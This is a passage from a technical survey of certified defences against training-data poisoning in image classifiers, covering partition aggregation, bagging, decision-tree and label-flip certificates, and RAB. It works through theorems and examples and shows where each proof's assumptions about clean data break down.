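In DPA, base classifiers that vote for neither of the two leading classes add nothing to the winner's lead. *Run-Off Election* (Rezaei, Banihashem and colleagues, 2023) uses these classifiers in a second round of voting. Each base classifier gives every class a score. In the first round it votes for its highest-scoring class, and in the second for whichever of the two leading classes it scores higher. Suppose 50 classifiers cast 20 votes for "dog", 14 for "cat" and 16 for other classes. If 12 of those 16 score "dog" above "cat", the second round ends 32 to 18, and the lead grows from 6 to 14.

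The attacker can now also raise two other classes above "dog" in the first round, so that "dog" is eliminated, or replace "cat" with a class that does better against "dog" in the second round. The certificate uses the smallest number of poisoned points that any of these routes could need.

Rezaei and colleagues describe an attacker who may add, remove or modify training points, and they report results for a budget of B altered points. But their theorem measures the attack by symmetric difference, so a modification uses two units of B. The symmetric difference must also be strictly less than the certificate's value, so a value of 10 means a certified radius of 9. In the version that uses DPA's parts, the hash depends only on the image, so a label flip affects a single base classifier.

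Their strongest CIFAR-10 result comes from training 32 networks on each of 50 parts of the training set and averaging the scores within each part. At B = 20, which corresponds to ten modified training points, this method certified 47.61% of test images, compared with 19.93% for Finite Aggregation with the same number of networks.

### Is the factor of two too cautious?

The factor of two assumes that removing a clean point can change a vote as easily as adding a poisoned one. This is true for some learning methods, such as a base classifier that copies the label of the nearest training image. Suppose the attacker picks a "dog" image that is the nearest in its part to the test image, and replaces it with a near-copy of the test image that is labelled "cat" and hashes to another part. If the next-nearest image in the old part is a cat, that part now votes "cat". The new part also votes "cat"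 because of the near-copy, so one modification has changed two votes. Since DPA's theorem has to hold for every base classifier, it must count a modification that changes parts as at least two changes.

With other learning methods, a base classifier's vote may be much harder to change. In *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026) tested the assumption that one label flip is enough. For each base classifier, they calculated how many flips in its part of the training set would make it vote for each other class. They then used these numbers to find the fewest flips an attacker would need to change the ensemble's prediction.

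With 10 parts on CIFAR-10, their certificate covered a median of 219 label flips across correctly classified images, while the standard formula cannot give more than 5. With 1,000 parts, the median was 173, about what the standard formula gives. The assumption is therefore very conservative when parts are large, but hardly at all when each part has only about 50 images, because a single flip can then change a vote. These figures come from a mathematical model of infinitely wide networks, with settings that make the base classifiers unusually robust, so the difference may be smaller for ordinary networks.

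A label flip also differs from a deletion because it replaces a correct label with a wrong one, whereas the part that held a point before it was modified only loses that point. Barash and colleagues' attacks show that leaving out training points can change a prediction, but those attacks could remove several points, chosen for that purpose. Losing one image out of 1,000 probably changes few votes.

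The defender could check this by retraining each part with each of its points removed, one at a time. If none of these deletions changes a vote on the test image, the attacker must remove at least two points from a part to change its vote without adding anything to it. With m modifications, he can then change at most m votes by adding the new versions of points and at most m/2, rounded down, by removals alone. In the example with a radius of 9, six modifications could change 6 + 3 = 9 votes, so the certificate would cover six modifications instead of four. This, too, is deduced from the proof and is not a published certificate.

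On CIFAR-10 the check would take 50,000 training runs. Levine and Feizi report 1.49 minutes per part, so the runs would take about 52 days on one graphics processor, although they could be done in parallel and reused for every test image. Also checking every pair of deletions within a part could extend the certificate to seven modifications, but would take about 25 million runs. Checks on deletions alone could never extend it beyond nine, because the new versions of ten modified images could change ten votes, and there are far too many possible images for the defender to try them all.

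## Bagging and its separate limits for insertion, deletion and modification

Partition aggregation uses a hash function to assign each training point to a base classifier, whereas bagging samples each classifier's training points at random. Jia and colleagues draw k points with replacement from a training set D of n points, so the same point can appear more than once. They train a base classifier on this subsample and record its label for the test input. A label's vote share is the probability that a classifier trained this way outputs that label, and the ensemble predicts the label with the largest share.

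Because a point can enter any number of subsamples, the defender calculates how likely a subsample is to contain a changed point, rather than counting affected classifiers as in DPA. Suppose an attacker modifies 172 of 60,000 points. Each draw misses all 172 with probability 59,828/60,000, so a subsample of 100 points contains none of them with probability (59,828/60,000)^100, or about 75%.

Those subsamples contain only points that D and D′ share, so the defender could have drawn them from D. Training on them gives the same classifiers and the same votes (or, if training is random, the same probabilities for each label). For the other 25%, the defender assumes the worst case, in which every classifier voted for the winner before the attack and votes for the runner-up after it.

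### The theorem and its corollaries

Let p₁ be a lower bound on the winner's vote share, p₂ an upper bound on the runner-up's, and g = p₁ − p₂ the gap between them. By Jia and colleagues' Theorem 1, the prediction is the same for every D′ within r edits of D if

(n′/n)^k − 2 · ((max(n, n′) − r)/n)^k + 1 < g

for every size n′ that D′ could have, from n − r to n + r. The certified radius is the largest r that passes this test. The term max(n, n′) − r is the number of points that D and D′ share when the edit count is exactly r. The full theorem also subtracts two rounding terms from g, because vote shares come in multiples of 1/n^k. With n = 60,000 and k = 100, each is below 10^−477, so the calculations here ignore them.

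If the attacker can make only one kind of change, r determines n′, and the inequality can be solved for r. Three corollaries give the results. In each case the limit is the largest whole number below the expression:

- only modifications: n · (1 − (1 − g/2)^(1/k))
- only deletions: n · (1 − (1 − g)^(1/k))
- only insertions: n · ((1 + g)^(1/k) − 1)

For n = 60,000, k = 100 and a gap of 0.5, the expressions come to 172.4 for modification, 414.5 for deletion and 243.8 for insertion. The prediction therefore stays the same after any 172 modifications, any 414 deletions or any 243 insertions. The table also includes a narrow gap and a wide one.

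| Vote-share gap | Modifications | Deletions | Insertions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 30 | 63 | 57 |
| 0.5 | 172 | 414 | 243 |
| 0.9 | 357 | 1,365 | 386 |

### Why modification has the lowest limit

When an attacker modifies points, each affected subsample can switch its vote from the winner to the runner-up. If a share q of the subsamples contains a modified point, the gap shrinks by up to 2q, so a gap of 0.5 can close when q reaches 25%. q is 24.95% with 172 modifications and 25.08% with 173.

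Inserting points creates new subsamples and makes every old one rarer by the same factor, so the attacker can't displace only those that voted for the winner. If a share q of the subsamples contains an inserted point, the old gap of 0.5 shrinks to 0.5 × (1 − q), and the new subsamples add at most q to the runner-up's vote share. These amounts are equal when q is one third, which takes 244 insertions.

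An attacker who only deletes points can't create new subsamples. At worst, every subsample that contained a deleted point had voted for the winner, and the runner-up gains no votes. A gap of 0.5 therefore closes only when the attacker has eliminated half of the original subsamples. Deleting 414 points eliminates 49.96% of them.

The ratios between the limits depend on the gap. When the gap is narrow, the defender can tolerate about twice as many insertions or deletions as modifications, much as in DPA. As the gap widens, the ratio of the insertion limit to the modification limit falls towards 1, while the deletion limit grows faster than either. If the gap were exactly 1, every subsample of D would vote for the winner, and deletions could not change the prediction as long as some data remained.

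### Mixed attacks

An attacker who can insert, delete and modify points can produce a training set of any size n′ from n − r to n + r. Jia and colleagues show that the worst case is n′ = n whenever r is at most n · (1 − (1/2)^(1/(k−1))), which is 418.6 in the example. When n′ = n, the attacker has removed as many points as he has added, which is equivalent to modifying them. The modification limit of 172 is well below 418.6, so it is also the limit for mixed attacks.

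The same is true for every gap. Since g can't exceed 1, the modification limit can't exceed n · (1 − (1/2)^(1/k)), which is always below the threshold. In Jia and colleagues' experiments, the curves for modification alone and for all three kinds of change coincide.

The single radius of 172 leaves out part of what the proof establishes. The proof uses only the size of D′ and the number of points it shares with D, so a defender can apply it separately to each combination of a removed points and b added ones. It covers up to 414 deletions alone or 243 insertions alone, and 172 of each together is just inside the limit. The largest total a + b for which every combination is covered is 243. The prediction therefore has a symmetric-difference radius of 243, although converting the edit radius gives only 172. Jia and colleagues report only edit counts, so the symmetric-difference radius of 243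 is deduced from their proof.

### The MNIST result

Jia and colleagues certify 91.1% accuracy on MNIST at 100 edits, using 1,000 base classifiers that are each trained on a subsample of 100 images. If an attacker modifies 100 of the 60,000 training images, about 15.4% of subsamples contain at least one modified image. A test image therefore counts towards the 91.1% only if it is classified correctly and the gap between its top two labels is more than 0.307.

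Nobody can calculate the exact vote shares, because there are 60,000^100 possible subsamples. Jia and colleagues estimate them from the 1,000 classifiers, with margins wide enough that the chance of overstating the radius for even one of the 10,000 test images is at most 0.1%. If the margins leave the leading label in doubt, the algorithm abstains. The margins also make the radii smaller. Even when all 1,000 classifiers agree, the lower bound on the leading label's share is 98.2%, which gives a radius of 393 instead of the 414 that a known share of 100% would give.

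The theorem is also about the true vote shares, which a defender who retrains on D′ with 1,000 new subsamples can only estimate. If the vote is close, the estimated winner can differ from the true one.

The random draws must also be independent of the attack. Chen and colleagues study a fixed collection of subsamples and show that it loses all robustness once the attacker can modify enough points to affect more than half of the subsamples. With 1,000 subsamples of 100 images, an MNIST image appears in 1.7 subsamples on average, but about 20 images appear in eight or more. An attacker who knew the draws in advance could target such images and could probably affect more than 500 subsamples with fewer than 100 modifications. Defenders who use ordinary bagging should therefore draw the subsamples after the data is final, or keep the draws secret. Hash bagging avoids the problem by limiting how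 many subsamples any one point can enter.

The limits also depend on the subsample size, k. At a gap of 0.5, cutting k from 100 to 30 would raise the modification limit on MNIST from 172 to 572. But classifiers trained on 30 images make more mistakes, so the gaps get smaller. On CIFAR-10, where Jia and colleagues use subsamples of 500 by default, a gap of 0.5 covers only 28 modifications.

The CIFAR-10 results improve when training starts from a network already trained on ImageNet, a much larger image collection, because this allows subsamples of 100. A gap of 0.5 then covers 143 modifications. The certificate counts only changes to the CIFAR-10 training set and relies on the assumption that nobody has poisoned the pretrained network.

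### What the tightness theorem means

Jia and colleagues also prove that their radius is tight, meaning that nobody can prove a larger one from p₁ and p₂ alone without making assumptions about the base learning algorithm. The theorem ignores the rounding terms and requires that p₁ and p₂ can both be shares of a single vote. For any number of edits above the radius, they construct a learning algorithm and a poisoned training set for which the prediction changes or the vote is tied.

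The proof uses an artificial algorithm that directly assigns each possible subsample whichever label does the most damage. The theorem therefore does not show that modifying 173 images would change the prediction of an ensemble of neural networks. When an attacker modifies 172 images, about 86% of the affected subsamples contain just one modified image among their 100, and the proof allows that one image to determine the subsample's label.

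Rose and Oprea call this assumption pessimistic. Their method gives the same radii as Jia and colleagues' when attackers can replace points with anything. It can give larger radii if attackers can move each point only a short distance and the defender adds noise to the data.

A defender can also get a larger radius without changing the proof by training more base classifiers. This narrows the margins around the estimated vote shares, which usually widens the certified gap. The theorem compares only certificates for bagging, so tightness does not mean that bagging is better than other defences.

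### Which set is the clean one?

Jia and colleagues treat D as the clean training set and D′ as the poisoned one. This suits a test on MNIST, where the aim is to find out how much damage a future attack could do. A defender who has collected data from strangers usually starts with D′, a set that may already contain poison, and wants to know whether the clean set D would have given the same prediction.

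For this, the defender needs the limit for the changes that would restore the clean set. The table shows the limits for a defender who holds 60,000 points and measures a gap of 0.5 on them, again with k = 100.

| What the attacker did | How to get back to the clean set | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Inserted points | Delete them | 414 |
| Deleted points | Insert them again | 243 |
| Modified points | Modify them back | 172 |
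| Any mixture | Any mixture | 172 |

Confusing insertion with deletion can make a prediction look safer than it is. If an attacker deleted 300 points, the clean set is 300 insertions away from the training set, which exceeds the insertion limit of 243. A defender who used the deletion limit of 414 instead would conclude, without justification, that the attack had not changed the prediction. If the attacker inserted points, using the insertion limit would only understate the guarantee, because the deletion limit is higher.

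Edit count and symmetric difference avoid the problem because they give the same value whether the change is measured from the clean set to the poisoned set or the other way round. The defender must still measure the gap on the set they have, since the gap on the clean set may be different.

Whether a record is missing or fake also matters in a hiring example from *Certifying Robustness to Programmable Data Bias in Decision Trees*. Five past applicants reach the same branch of a decision tree, and the employer had accepted four of them. If one record may be missing from that branch, the calculation adds a record, and the true share of acceptances is between 4/6 and 5/6. If one of the five records may be fake, the calculation removes a record, and the share is between 3/4 and 1. Acceptance remains the majority outcome in both cases.

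### A guarantee for deletions: decision trees

That work builds on Drews, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2019), in *Proving Data-Poisoning Robustness in Decision Trees*, who consider only an attacker who has inserted points. Given a training set T and a limit m, their tool, Antidote, checks a prediction against

{T′ ⊆ T : |T \ T′| ≤ m},

which is the collection of all subsets left after removing up to m points. If the attacker inserted at most m points, the clean set is one of these subsets, although the defender doesn't know which. The certificate therefore protects against past insertions by covering deletions from the set in hand.

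In a small example, the training set has 13 numbers, each labelled white or black. The learning algorithm builds a decision tree that splits them by whether they are at most 10. Seven of the nine numbers that are at most 10 are white, and the four larger numbers are all black, so the tree classifies a new input of 5 as white. If an attacker may have inserted up to two of the 13 points, there are 92 possible clean sets: one with nothing removed, 13 with one point removed and 78 with two removed.

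Antidote calculates a range for every quantity that the learning algorithm uses, wide enough to include its value for all 92 sets, instead of training a tree on each set. Splitting at 10 remains a best choice whichever two points are removed. The share of white points among the numbers up to 10 is at least 5/7, so the answer for 5 is always white. On larger datasets, several splits may each be best for some of the possible clean sets, and Antidote has to follow all of those splits.

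Antidote took 90 seconds to prove that removing any 192 images from a training set of 13,007 ones and sevens would not change the prediction for one image of a 7. Checking the subsets one by one would have meant training about 10^432 trees. Unlike bagging, Antidote certifies an ordinary decision tree, without voting or sampling. However, the ranges can be too wide, and Antidote then fails to certify some predictions that no attack within the limit could change, so a failure does not mean that an attack exists.

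The certificate doesn't cover modifications. If an attacker modified 192 images, deleting them wouldn't restore the clean training set, because the 192 originals would still be missing.

### A guarantee for insertions: average loss

Steinhardt and colleagues' bound on average test loss covers only insertions into a clean set. The loss on a point is a non-negative number that measures how badly the model does on it. After removing outliers, the defender chooses the model with the lowest total loss.

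They first approximate the test loss by the average loss on the clean training data. Inserted points can only add to the total, so the loss on the clean data is at most the loss on the clean and poisoned data together. If the attacker inserts a fraction ε of the clean set's size, the worst he can do to this combined loss is at most

average loss on the clean data + ε × largest loss on any point that passes the outlier filter,

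calculated for any one model. To make the bound as low as possible, an algorithm alternates between finding the worst point for the current model and adjusting the model to it. The points it finds along the way form an attack, which shows how close the bound is to what an attacker can achieve.

On ones and sevens, the attacks they tried caused at most 4% error, below their bound of 7%. The same kind of filter, again with the true class centres, gave much less protection on IMDB, a collection of 25,000 film reviews labelled as positive or negative. Inserting 750 reviews, or 3%, raised the test error from 12% to 23%. The reviews contain almost 90,000 different words, many of them irrelevant to the label, which gives an attacker many ways to construct harmful points that pass the filter.

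The argument fails if the attacker can also delete points. Removing clean examples on which the model does badly could make the total loss on the remaining data lower than the loss on the full clean set. Modification causes the same problem because it removes the original point.

The calculation also requires the clean data, which a defender normally doesn't have once a system is in use. Steinhardt and colleagues therefore intend the calculation for the design stage, when a defender can test an outlier filter on datasets known to be clean before relying on the filter elsewhere.

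## Label-flip certificates and the features they trust

DPA and bagging both assume the attacker can replace a whole training point. If the attacker can change only labels, the defender can rely on the features of every point, and the certified radii are often much larger. But the certificate then doesn't cover any change to the features.

### Flipping labels at random

In *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing*, Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues (2020) defend against label flips by adding random flips of their own. In principle, the defender flips each training label with probability q, trains a classifier on the noisy labels and records its prediction for the test input. The defender repeats this many times and returns the most frequent prediction. Let p be that prediction's share of the vote.

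An attacker who flips a few labels barely changes the mixture of noisy training sets, because the random flips could have produced the same labels anyway. Rosenfeld and colleagues measure the change with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. With two classes, r flipped labels give a divergence of

r · (1 − 2q) · ln((1 − q)/q).

The winner stays the same as long as this is at most −½ · ln(4p(1 − p)), so the certified radius is

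r = ⌊−ln(4p(1 − p)) / (2(1 − 2q) · ln((1 − q)/q))⌋.

If q is 0.3 and the winner has 99% of the vote, the radius is only 4. A radius of 100 requires the losing class to win at most about one in 10^30 of the noisy training runs. Nobody could confirm such a small probability by training classifiers and counting votes, so the defender has to calculate it.

More noise lowers the required majority. At q = 0.45, the losing class can get at most about one vote in 220 for a certified radius of 100 flips. But noisier labels also make the votes closer. On distinguishing the digits 1 and 7, where guessing would give 50% accuracy, Rosenfeld and colleagues certify 89.2% accuracy at 100 flips with q = 0.3, and 71.2% with q = 0.475. At 2,000 flips the higher noise level does better, with 63.8% compared to 40.9%.

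### A calculation in place of many training runs

Rosenfeld and colleagues can calculate the vote because they use a linear classifier on fixed features. A feature map, such as a neural network trained earlier on other images, turns each image into a list of numbers. The defender then fits a linear model to the labels by least squares. For a given test input, the output of this model is a weighted sum of the training labels,

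α₁y₁ + α₂y₂ + … + αₙyₙ,

where each label y is 0 or 1. The classifier predicts 1 if the sum is at least ½. The weights α depend on the features of the training points and the test input, but not on the labels, so the defender computes them once and they remain valid however the labels change.

Random flips make the sum random. The Chernoff bound, which limits how often a sum of independent random terms is far from its average, gives an upper limit on the chance that the sum ends up on the wrong side of ½. The defender puts this limit into the formula for the radius. The method draws no random samples, so its certificates have no error rate, unlike those for bagging.

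Suppose 1,000 training labels are all 1 and each has a weight of 1/1,000. With q = 0.3, about 700 are still 1 after the random flips. The Chernoff bound puts the chance that 500 or fewer remain at about 10^−38, which gives a certified radius of 126 flips. An attacker would need about 500 flips to change this prediction, so the certificate is cautious. Rosenfeld and colleagues also give a tighter formula that certifies roughly twice as many flips for the same vote share, but it can take a long time to compute.

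On CIFAR-10, the method certified 50% accuracy at 175 flips. On Dogfish, a set of 1,800 training photographs of dogs and fish, simple attacks with at most 23 flips changed an undefended network's prediction for more than 99% of test images. The certified classifier kept 81.3% accuracy against any 23 flips.

### Where the proof needs clean features

The algorithm's list of inputs describes only the labels as "potentially adversarial". The proof compares two lists of labels for the same feature vectors. The defender computes the weights from those vectors, so altering one training image can change every weight in the sum.

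For example, suppose ten training points each have label 1 and a single feature with value 1, and the test input also has the value 1. Least squares gives each label a weight of 1/10, so the weighted sum is 1 and the prediction is 1. An attacker who can only flip labels needs six flips to bring the sum below ½. But if he changes one point's feature from 1 to 10 and leaves its label alone, the sum drops to 19/109, or about 0.17, and the prediction becomes 0 even though every training label is still 1. Random label noise does not prevent this, because no labelling of the altered training set can produce a larger sum.

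Rosenfeld and colleagues suggest that their method is also a certified defence against clean-label attacks, in which the attacker alters images but not their labels. They argue that changing an image so that it doesn't match its label is "theoretically equivalent" to changing the label so that it doesn't match the image. The example contradicts this for their own algorithm, because a flipped label changes only one term of the sum, while an altered feature vector can change all of them.

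The feature map must not depend on the training labels. Rosenfeld and colleagues warn that learning features from poisoned labels could make the classifier worse. Doing so would also invalidate the certificate, because each flipped label could then change the features and therefore the weights.

### SS-DPA, step by step

Levine and Feizi designed SS-DPA, their variant of DPA for label flips, around semi-supervised learning, which combines many unlabelled examples with a few labelled ones. The defender proceeds as follows:

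1. Set the labels aside and sort all the training images by their pixel values, comparing the first pixel, then the second, and so on.
2. Deal the sorted images into k parts in rotation. The image with rank 0 goes to part 0, the next to part 1, and after part k − 1 the deal returns to part 0.
3. Train a feature extractor on all the images without labels. For MNIST, this is a network that learns to recognise how far an image has been rotated.
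4. Train one base classifier for each part, using the shared features and only the labels in that part.
5. Let the base classifiers vote, as in DPA.

Theorem 2 sets the radius r at half the winner's lead after allowing for ties, the same formula as in DPA's theorem. The prediction stays the same for every training set that differs from D in at most r labels, provided that no image occurs twice in D.

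Levine and Feizi start their proof from the fact that D and D′ contain the same images, which they write as samples(T) = samples(U). Sorting therefore gives the same list for both, and every image stays in its part. They use this fact again when they give the base classifiers for D′ the unlabelled images of D. Because the parts and the shared features are fixed, each flipped label affects one base classifier and can change at most one vote.

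| Dataset | Parts | Labels per part | Accuracy of a base classifier | Accuracy of the ensemble | Median radius (label flips) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 50 | 80.77% | 95.62% | 485 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 20 | 57.65% | 93.90% | 645 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1,000 | 89.06% | 90.89% | 25 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 200 | 86.25% | 90.33% | 124 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 50 | 75.83% | 89.02% | 392 |
| GTSRB | 400 | about 98 | 83.60% | 95.80% | 176 |

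The median of 25 for CIFAR-10 with 50 parts looks slightly too high, because a unanimous vote reaches 25 only if the winner has the lowest class number. Some of the reported medians may therefore be one higher than the theorem supports.

Trusting the images helps far more on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST. With 1,000 parts on CIFAR-10, the shared features raise a base classifier's accuracy from 23% under DPA to 76%, and the best median rises from 9 flips to 392. On MNIST the best median rises only from 509 flips to 645, so a defender who chooses SS-DPA there gains 136 flips but loses all protection against inserted, deleted or altered images.

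### One image can change every part

Levine and Feizi say plainly that sorting works because the unlabelled images are "clean". A small case shows what happens otherwise. Suppose there are nine images, a to i in sorted order, and three parts:

- part 0: a, d, g
- part 1: b, e, h
- part 2: c, f, i

An attacker inserts an image that sorts first, such as a completely black one. Every other image moves down one rank and into the next part, so all three parts change, but the old groups stay together. Images a, d and g now form part 1; b, e and h form part 2; and c, f and i join the new image in part 0. If training did not depend on the part's number, only one classifier would differ. But Levine and Feizi use that number as the random seed, so each group's classifier now trains with a different seed and may vote differently.

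An image that sorts into the middle breaks up the groups themselves. If it lands between d and e, the parts become

- part 0: a, d, f, i
- part 1: b, the new image, g
- part 2: c, e, h

and each of the three classifiers trains on a different group from before.

Altering an existing image can have the same effect. In MNIST the digits sit in the centre and the corner pixels are black. If the attacker brightens the first pixel of one image by one grey level, that image moves to the end of the sorted list, and every image after it moves up one rank. If it started in the middle of the list, about 30,000 others change parts. With 3,000 parts, about ten of the 20 images in each part change.

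The new base classifiers would probably be about as accurate as the old ones, so a clear majority would usually remain. But Theorem 2 relies on a limit on the number of changed votes, and here all 3,000 could change. These attacks follow from how SS-DPA assigns the parts, and Levine and Feizi did not test them.

A hash of the image alone, as in DPA, avoids this problem with ranks. When Levine and Feizi tried this version, the median fell only slightly, from 645 to 606 on MNIST and from 392 to 387 on CIFAR-10. They chose sorting because it gives parts of equal size, which makes the base classifiers slightly more accurate on average.

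### The shared feature extractor

The other dependence on clean images remains after hashing, because all the base classifiers use features from one extractor, which trains on every image. Altering a single image may change the features the extractor produces for all the others. Every base classifier could then change, including those whose parts do not contain the altered image.

The proof sets no limit on how much one image can affect the extractor, though one among 50,000 may well have little effect. Theorem 2 therefore guarantees nothing against even one altered feature vector, so a certified radius of 645 label flips can't be converted into a radius of one modification.

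A defender could restore some protection by learning the extractor from a separate collection that the attacker cannot reach, much as Jia and colleagues started from a network trained on ImageNet. If the defender also assigns images to parts by hashing, each base classifier depends only on its own part and on the extractor, which the attacker cannot change. DPA's theorem then applies, and altering one image changes at most two votes. The defender must trust the separate collection instead of the training images.

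### 13,007 labels and two clusters

The largest certified radius that Levine and Feizi report relies almost entirely on trusted images. They split the 13,007 training images of the digits 1 and 7 into 13,007 parts, so each base classifier has one labelled image. Before using any labels, they run a clustering algorithm that finds two centres and assigns each image to the nearer centre. Most of the 1s end up in one cluster and most of the 7s in the other.

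Each base classifier then gives the test image the same label as its labelled image if the two are in the same cluster, and the other label if they are not. The 13,007 votes therefore decide only which cluster holds the ones and which holds the sevens.

The classifier is right for 95.5% of test images, and every prediction has a certified radius of 5,952 flips, or 45.8% of the labels. The formula implies that 12,456 labels support the winning answer and 551 oppose it. After 5,952 flips the count is 6,504 to 6,503. One more flip can reverse the result, which changes every prediction because all test images share the same vote.

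Nearly half the labels can be wrong because the classifier uses them so little. The images determine the two centres, and the radius does not cover any change to the images. In MNIST, each centre is the average of about 6,500 images, so altering one image moves it by at most 0.04 grey levels in any pixel if both clusters keep the same members. But some features, such as income, have no fixed upper limit, so one sufficiently extreme record could form a cluster by itself and leave all the genuine records in the other. The classifier would then give nearly every test input the same label, even though all the training labels were correct.

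### Exact certificates for label flips

The certificates above give lower bounds on the number of flips that could change a prediction. In *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning*, Sabanayagam, Gosch and colleagues (2024) instead calculate whether any attack within a given budget would succeed. They use a mathematical result that, as a neural network's width grows without limit, training it becomes equivalent to training a support vector machine, a simpler classifier that compares inputs through a table of similarities. The table depends on the network's design and the features, but not on the labels.

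With the table fixed, finding the worst set of flips becomes an optimisation problem that existing software can solve exactly, though only for a few hundred labelled points. The method suits graph neural networks, which classify the nodes of a graph and often have few labels. In the Karate Club, a small social network, flipping a single label lowered the accuracy of one common type of graph neural network by 50%. The calculation applies only if the attacker changes nothing but labels, because altering even one node's features or links would also change the table. The equivalence is also only approximate for real neural networks, which have finite width.

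Mohgaonkar and colleagues made the calculation fast enough for CIFAR-10. They set the support vector machine to limit the influence of each training point so strictly that every point reaches the limit, whatever its label. With two classes, labelled +1 and −1, the prediction then depends only on the sign of

y₁Q₁ + y₂Q₂ + … + yₙQₙ,

where Q is the similarity between a training point and the test input. As in Rosenfeld and colleagues' method, the features set the weights and the attacker controls only the labels.

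Suppose this sum has four terms, 3, 3, 2 and −1, which total 7. Flipping a label reverses the sign of its term. The best attack starts with the largest terms that support the prediction, so the first flip reduces the total to 1 and the second to −5. The prediction changes after two flips, so the exact radius is 1. For CIFAR-10's ten classes, the calculation takes more steps but is still practical.

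Mohgaonkar and colleagues used this to certify a single model without a vote. On CIFAR-10, the model had useful certified accuracy at 1,000 flips, whereas SS-DPA with 1,000 parts cannot certify more than 500. They ask whether splitting the data makes some models less robust than they would be on their own. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, they use the feature extractor that Levine and Feizi trained on all the images, so they trust the same features.

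*Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (Gosch, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents certificates that work with any type of graph network and cover attacks that change links as well as labels. They still depend on node features that the attacker cannot alter.

*On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* also assumes that the attacker can change only labels, but it measures a dataset's robustness rather than proposing a defence. It looks for the smallest number of flips after which some linear classifier fits every training label and gives the test point the label the attacker wants. The largest safe number of flips is one less than this minimum. In a set of handwritten digits, flipping two labels among thousands was enough to allow a 0 to be classified as a 4.

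Finding the minimum is hard, so the paper splits the data into parts, solves each part exactly and adds up the results. Any classifier that fits the whole poisoned set also fits each part, so the total can't exceed the true minimum. However, the definition considers only classifiers that fit every label. If the training data contains errors that no linear classifier can fit, a learner that tolerates mistakes might give the answer the attacker wants after fewer flips.

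### When can a defender trust the features?

*On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* defends the narrow threat model by arguing that altering features can be difficult, whereas labels from outside sources often contain errors and are easy to manipulate. Outsourced labelling fits this description well. Suppose a company photographs road signs from its own cars and pays another firm to label the pictures. If the company keeps the originals and accepts only a list of picture numbers and labels, the labelling firm can't change the features. The certificate covers the firm's mistakes as well as sabotage. On MNIST, mislabelling 1% of the images would flip 600 labels, within SS-DPA's median radius of 645.

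The same company would lose this protection if it trained on image files sent back by the labelling firm, because the firm could have altered them. It could also lose the protection through its own data cleaning, for example by discarding every picture on which two annotators disagree. A dishonest annotator could then remove pictures from the training set by labelling them wrongly, and under SS-DPA each removal shifts the ranks and changes the extractor's training data. The company could avoid this by keeping the disputed pictures in the sorted list and in the extractor's training data, and leaving out only their labels. Each missing label would then affect one vote, by the same reasoning as in Theorem 2.

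Spam filters fit the threat model less well. Rosenfeld and colleagues use the example of an attacker who labels genuine emails as spam and spam as harmless, but spammers also write many of the emails that the filter learns from, so they control features as well as labels. A label-flip certificate covers the false labels only if the set of emails would have been the same without the attack.

Label-flip certificates suit images collected from the web even less well. The attack on expired domains described earlier changes the pictures but not the labels, so these certificates give no protection against it. They include the one from Sabanayagam and colleagues, who cite the work on this attack as evidence that poisoning is practical and note that 60 US dollars would have been enough to poison several widely used datasets.

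## Certificates that limit how far each point may move

The symmetric difference and the edit count are the same whether a point changes slightly or completely. Many attackers keep their changes small to avoid notice. A defender who assumes small changes can sometimes certify against many more changed points, but the certificate then needs a second limit, on how far each point may move.

### RAB: one distance for the whole training set

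Weber, Xu and colleagues (*RAB*, 2020) defend against backdoor attacks by adding noise to the training features, much as Rosenfeld and colleagues randomly flip labels. The defender adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel of every training image and trains a classifier on the result, then repeats this many times with fresh noise and takes a majority vote of the classifiers.

The certificate treats the training set as one long list of numbers. If the attacker changes image i by δᵢ, the size of the whole attack is

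√(‖δ₁‖² + ‖δ₂‖² + … + ‖δₙ‖²),

where ‖δᵢ‖ is the Euclidean distance between the old image and the new one, that is, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. The prediction stays the same as long as the size of the attack is less than

(σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)).

Here p₁ is a lower bound on the winner's share of the vote, p₂ is an upper bound on the runner-up's, and Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33.

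The proof works because the attack moves the centre of the noise without changing its shape, so the overlap between the original and shifted noise depends only on the distance moved relative to σ. If there are two classes and the winning class has a 99% share, a shift of 2.33σ could at worst reduce that share to one half. With σ at 0.5, the certified radius is therefore about 1.16.

If an attacker moves m images by a distance of ε each, the sum under the square root is mε², so the size of the attack is ε√m. Quadrupling the number of images therefore only doubles the size. Moving 100 images by 0.1 each gives an attack of size 1, the same as moving one image by 1.

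Replacing an image can count as a very large change in this unit. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, turning a completely black MNIST image white changes each of its 784 pixels by 1, a distance of √784 = 28. Two real digits are closer together because most of their pixels are black, but a certificate against arbitrary replacement has to allow for a distance of 28.

The largest radius Weber and colleagues report for MNIST is 2, which they certified for 49% to 97% of test images, depending on the attack and the noise. That radius just fails to cover an attacker turning four black pixels white in a single image. Yet it would cover brightening one pixel by two grey levels in all 60,000 training images, a distance of only 1.92.

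Training more of the noisy classifiers would not make a radius of 28 achievable. Because the defender estimates the vote shares by sampling, even a unanimous vote among 1,000 classifiers gives a radius of only about 2.46σ. A radius of 28 would need a σ of more than 11, and that much noise would obscure images whose pixels range from 0 to 1.

In their main experiments, Weber and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained networks on 60 images, or 0.1% of the MNIST training set. They tested triggers of size 0.1 on inputs for which the attack had fooled an ordinary network. RAB classified about 40% of these inputs correctly and certified 23–24%. The certificate covers the fine-tuning data but not the data used to pretrain the networks.

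Weber and colleagues also give a radius per image for attacks that add the same pattern to r images. It equals the radius for the whole training set divided by √r, so if the attacker poisons 100 images, a radius of 2 for the whole set becomes 0.2 per image. Anyone comparing RAB with other defences needs to know which of the two radii RAB's figures refer to.

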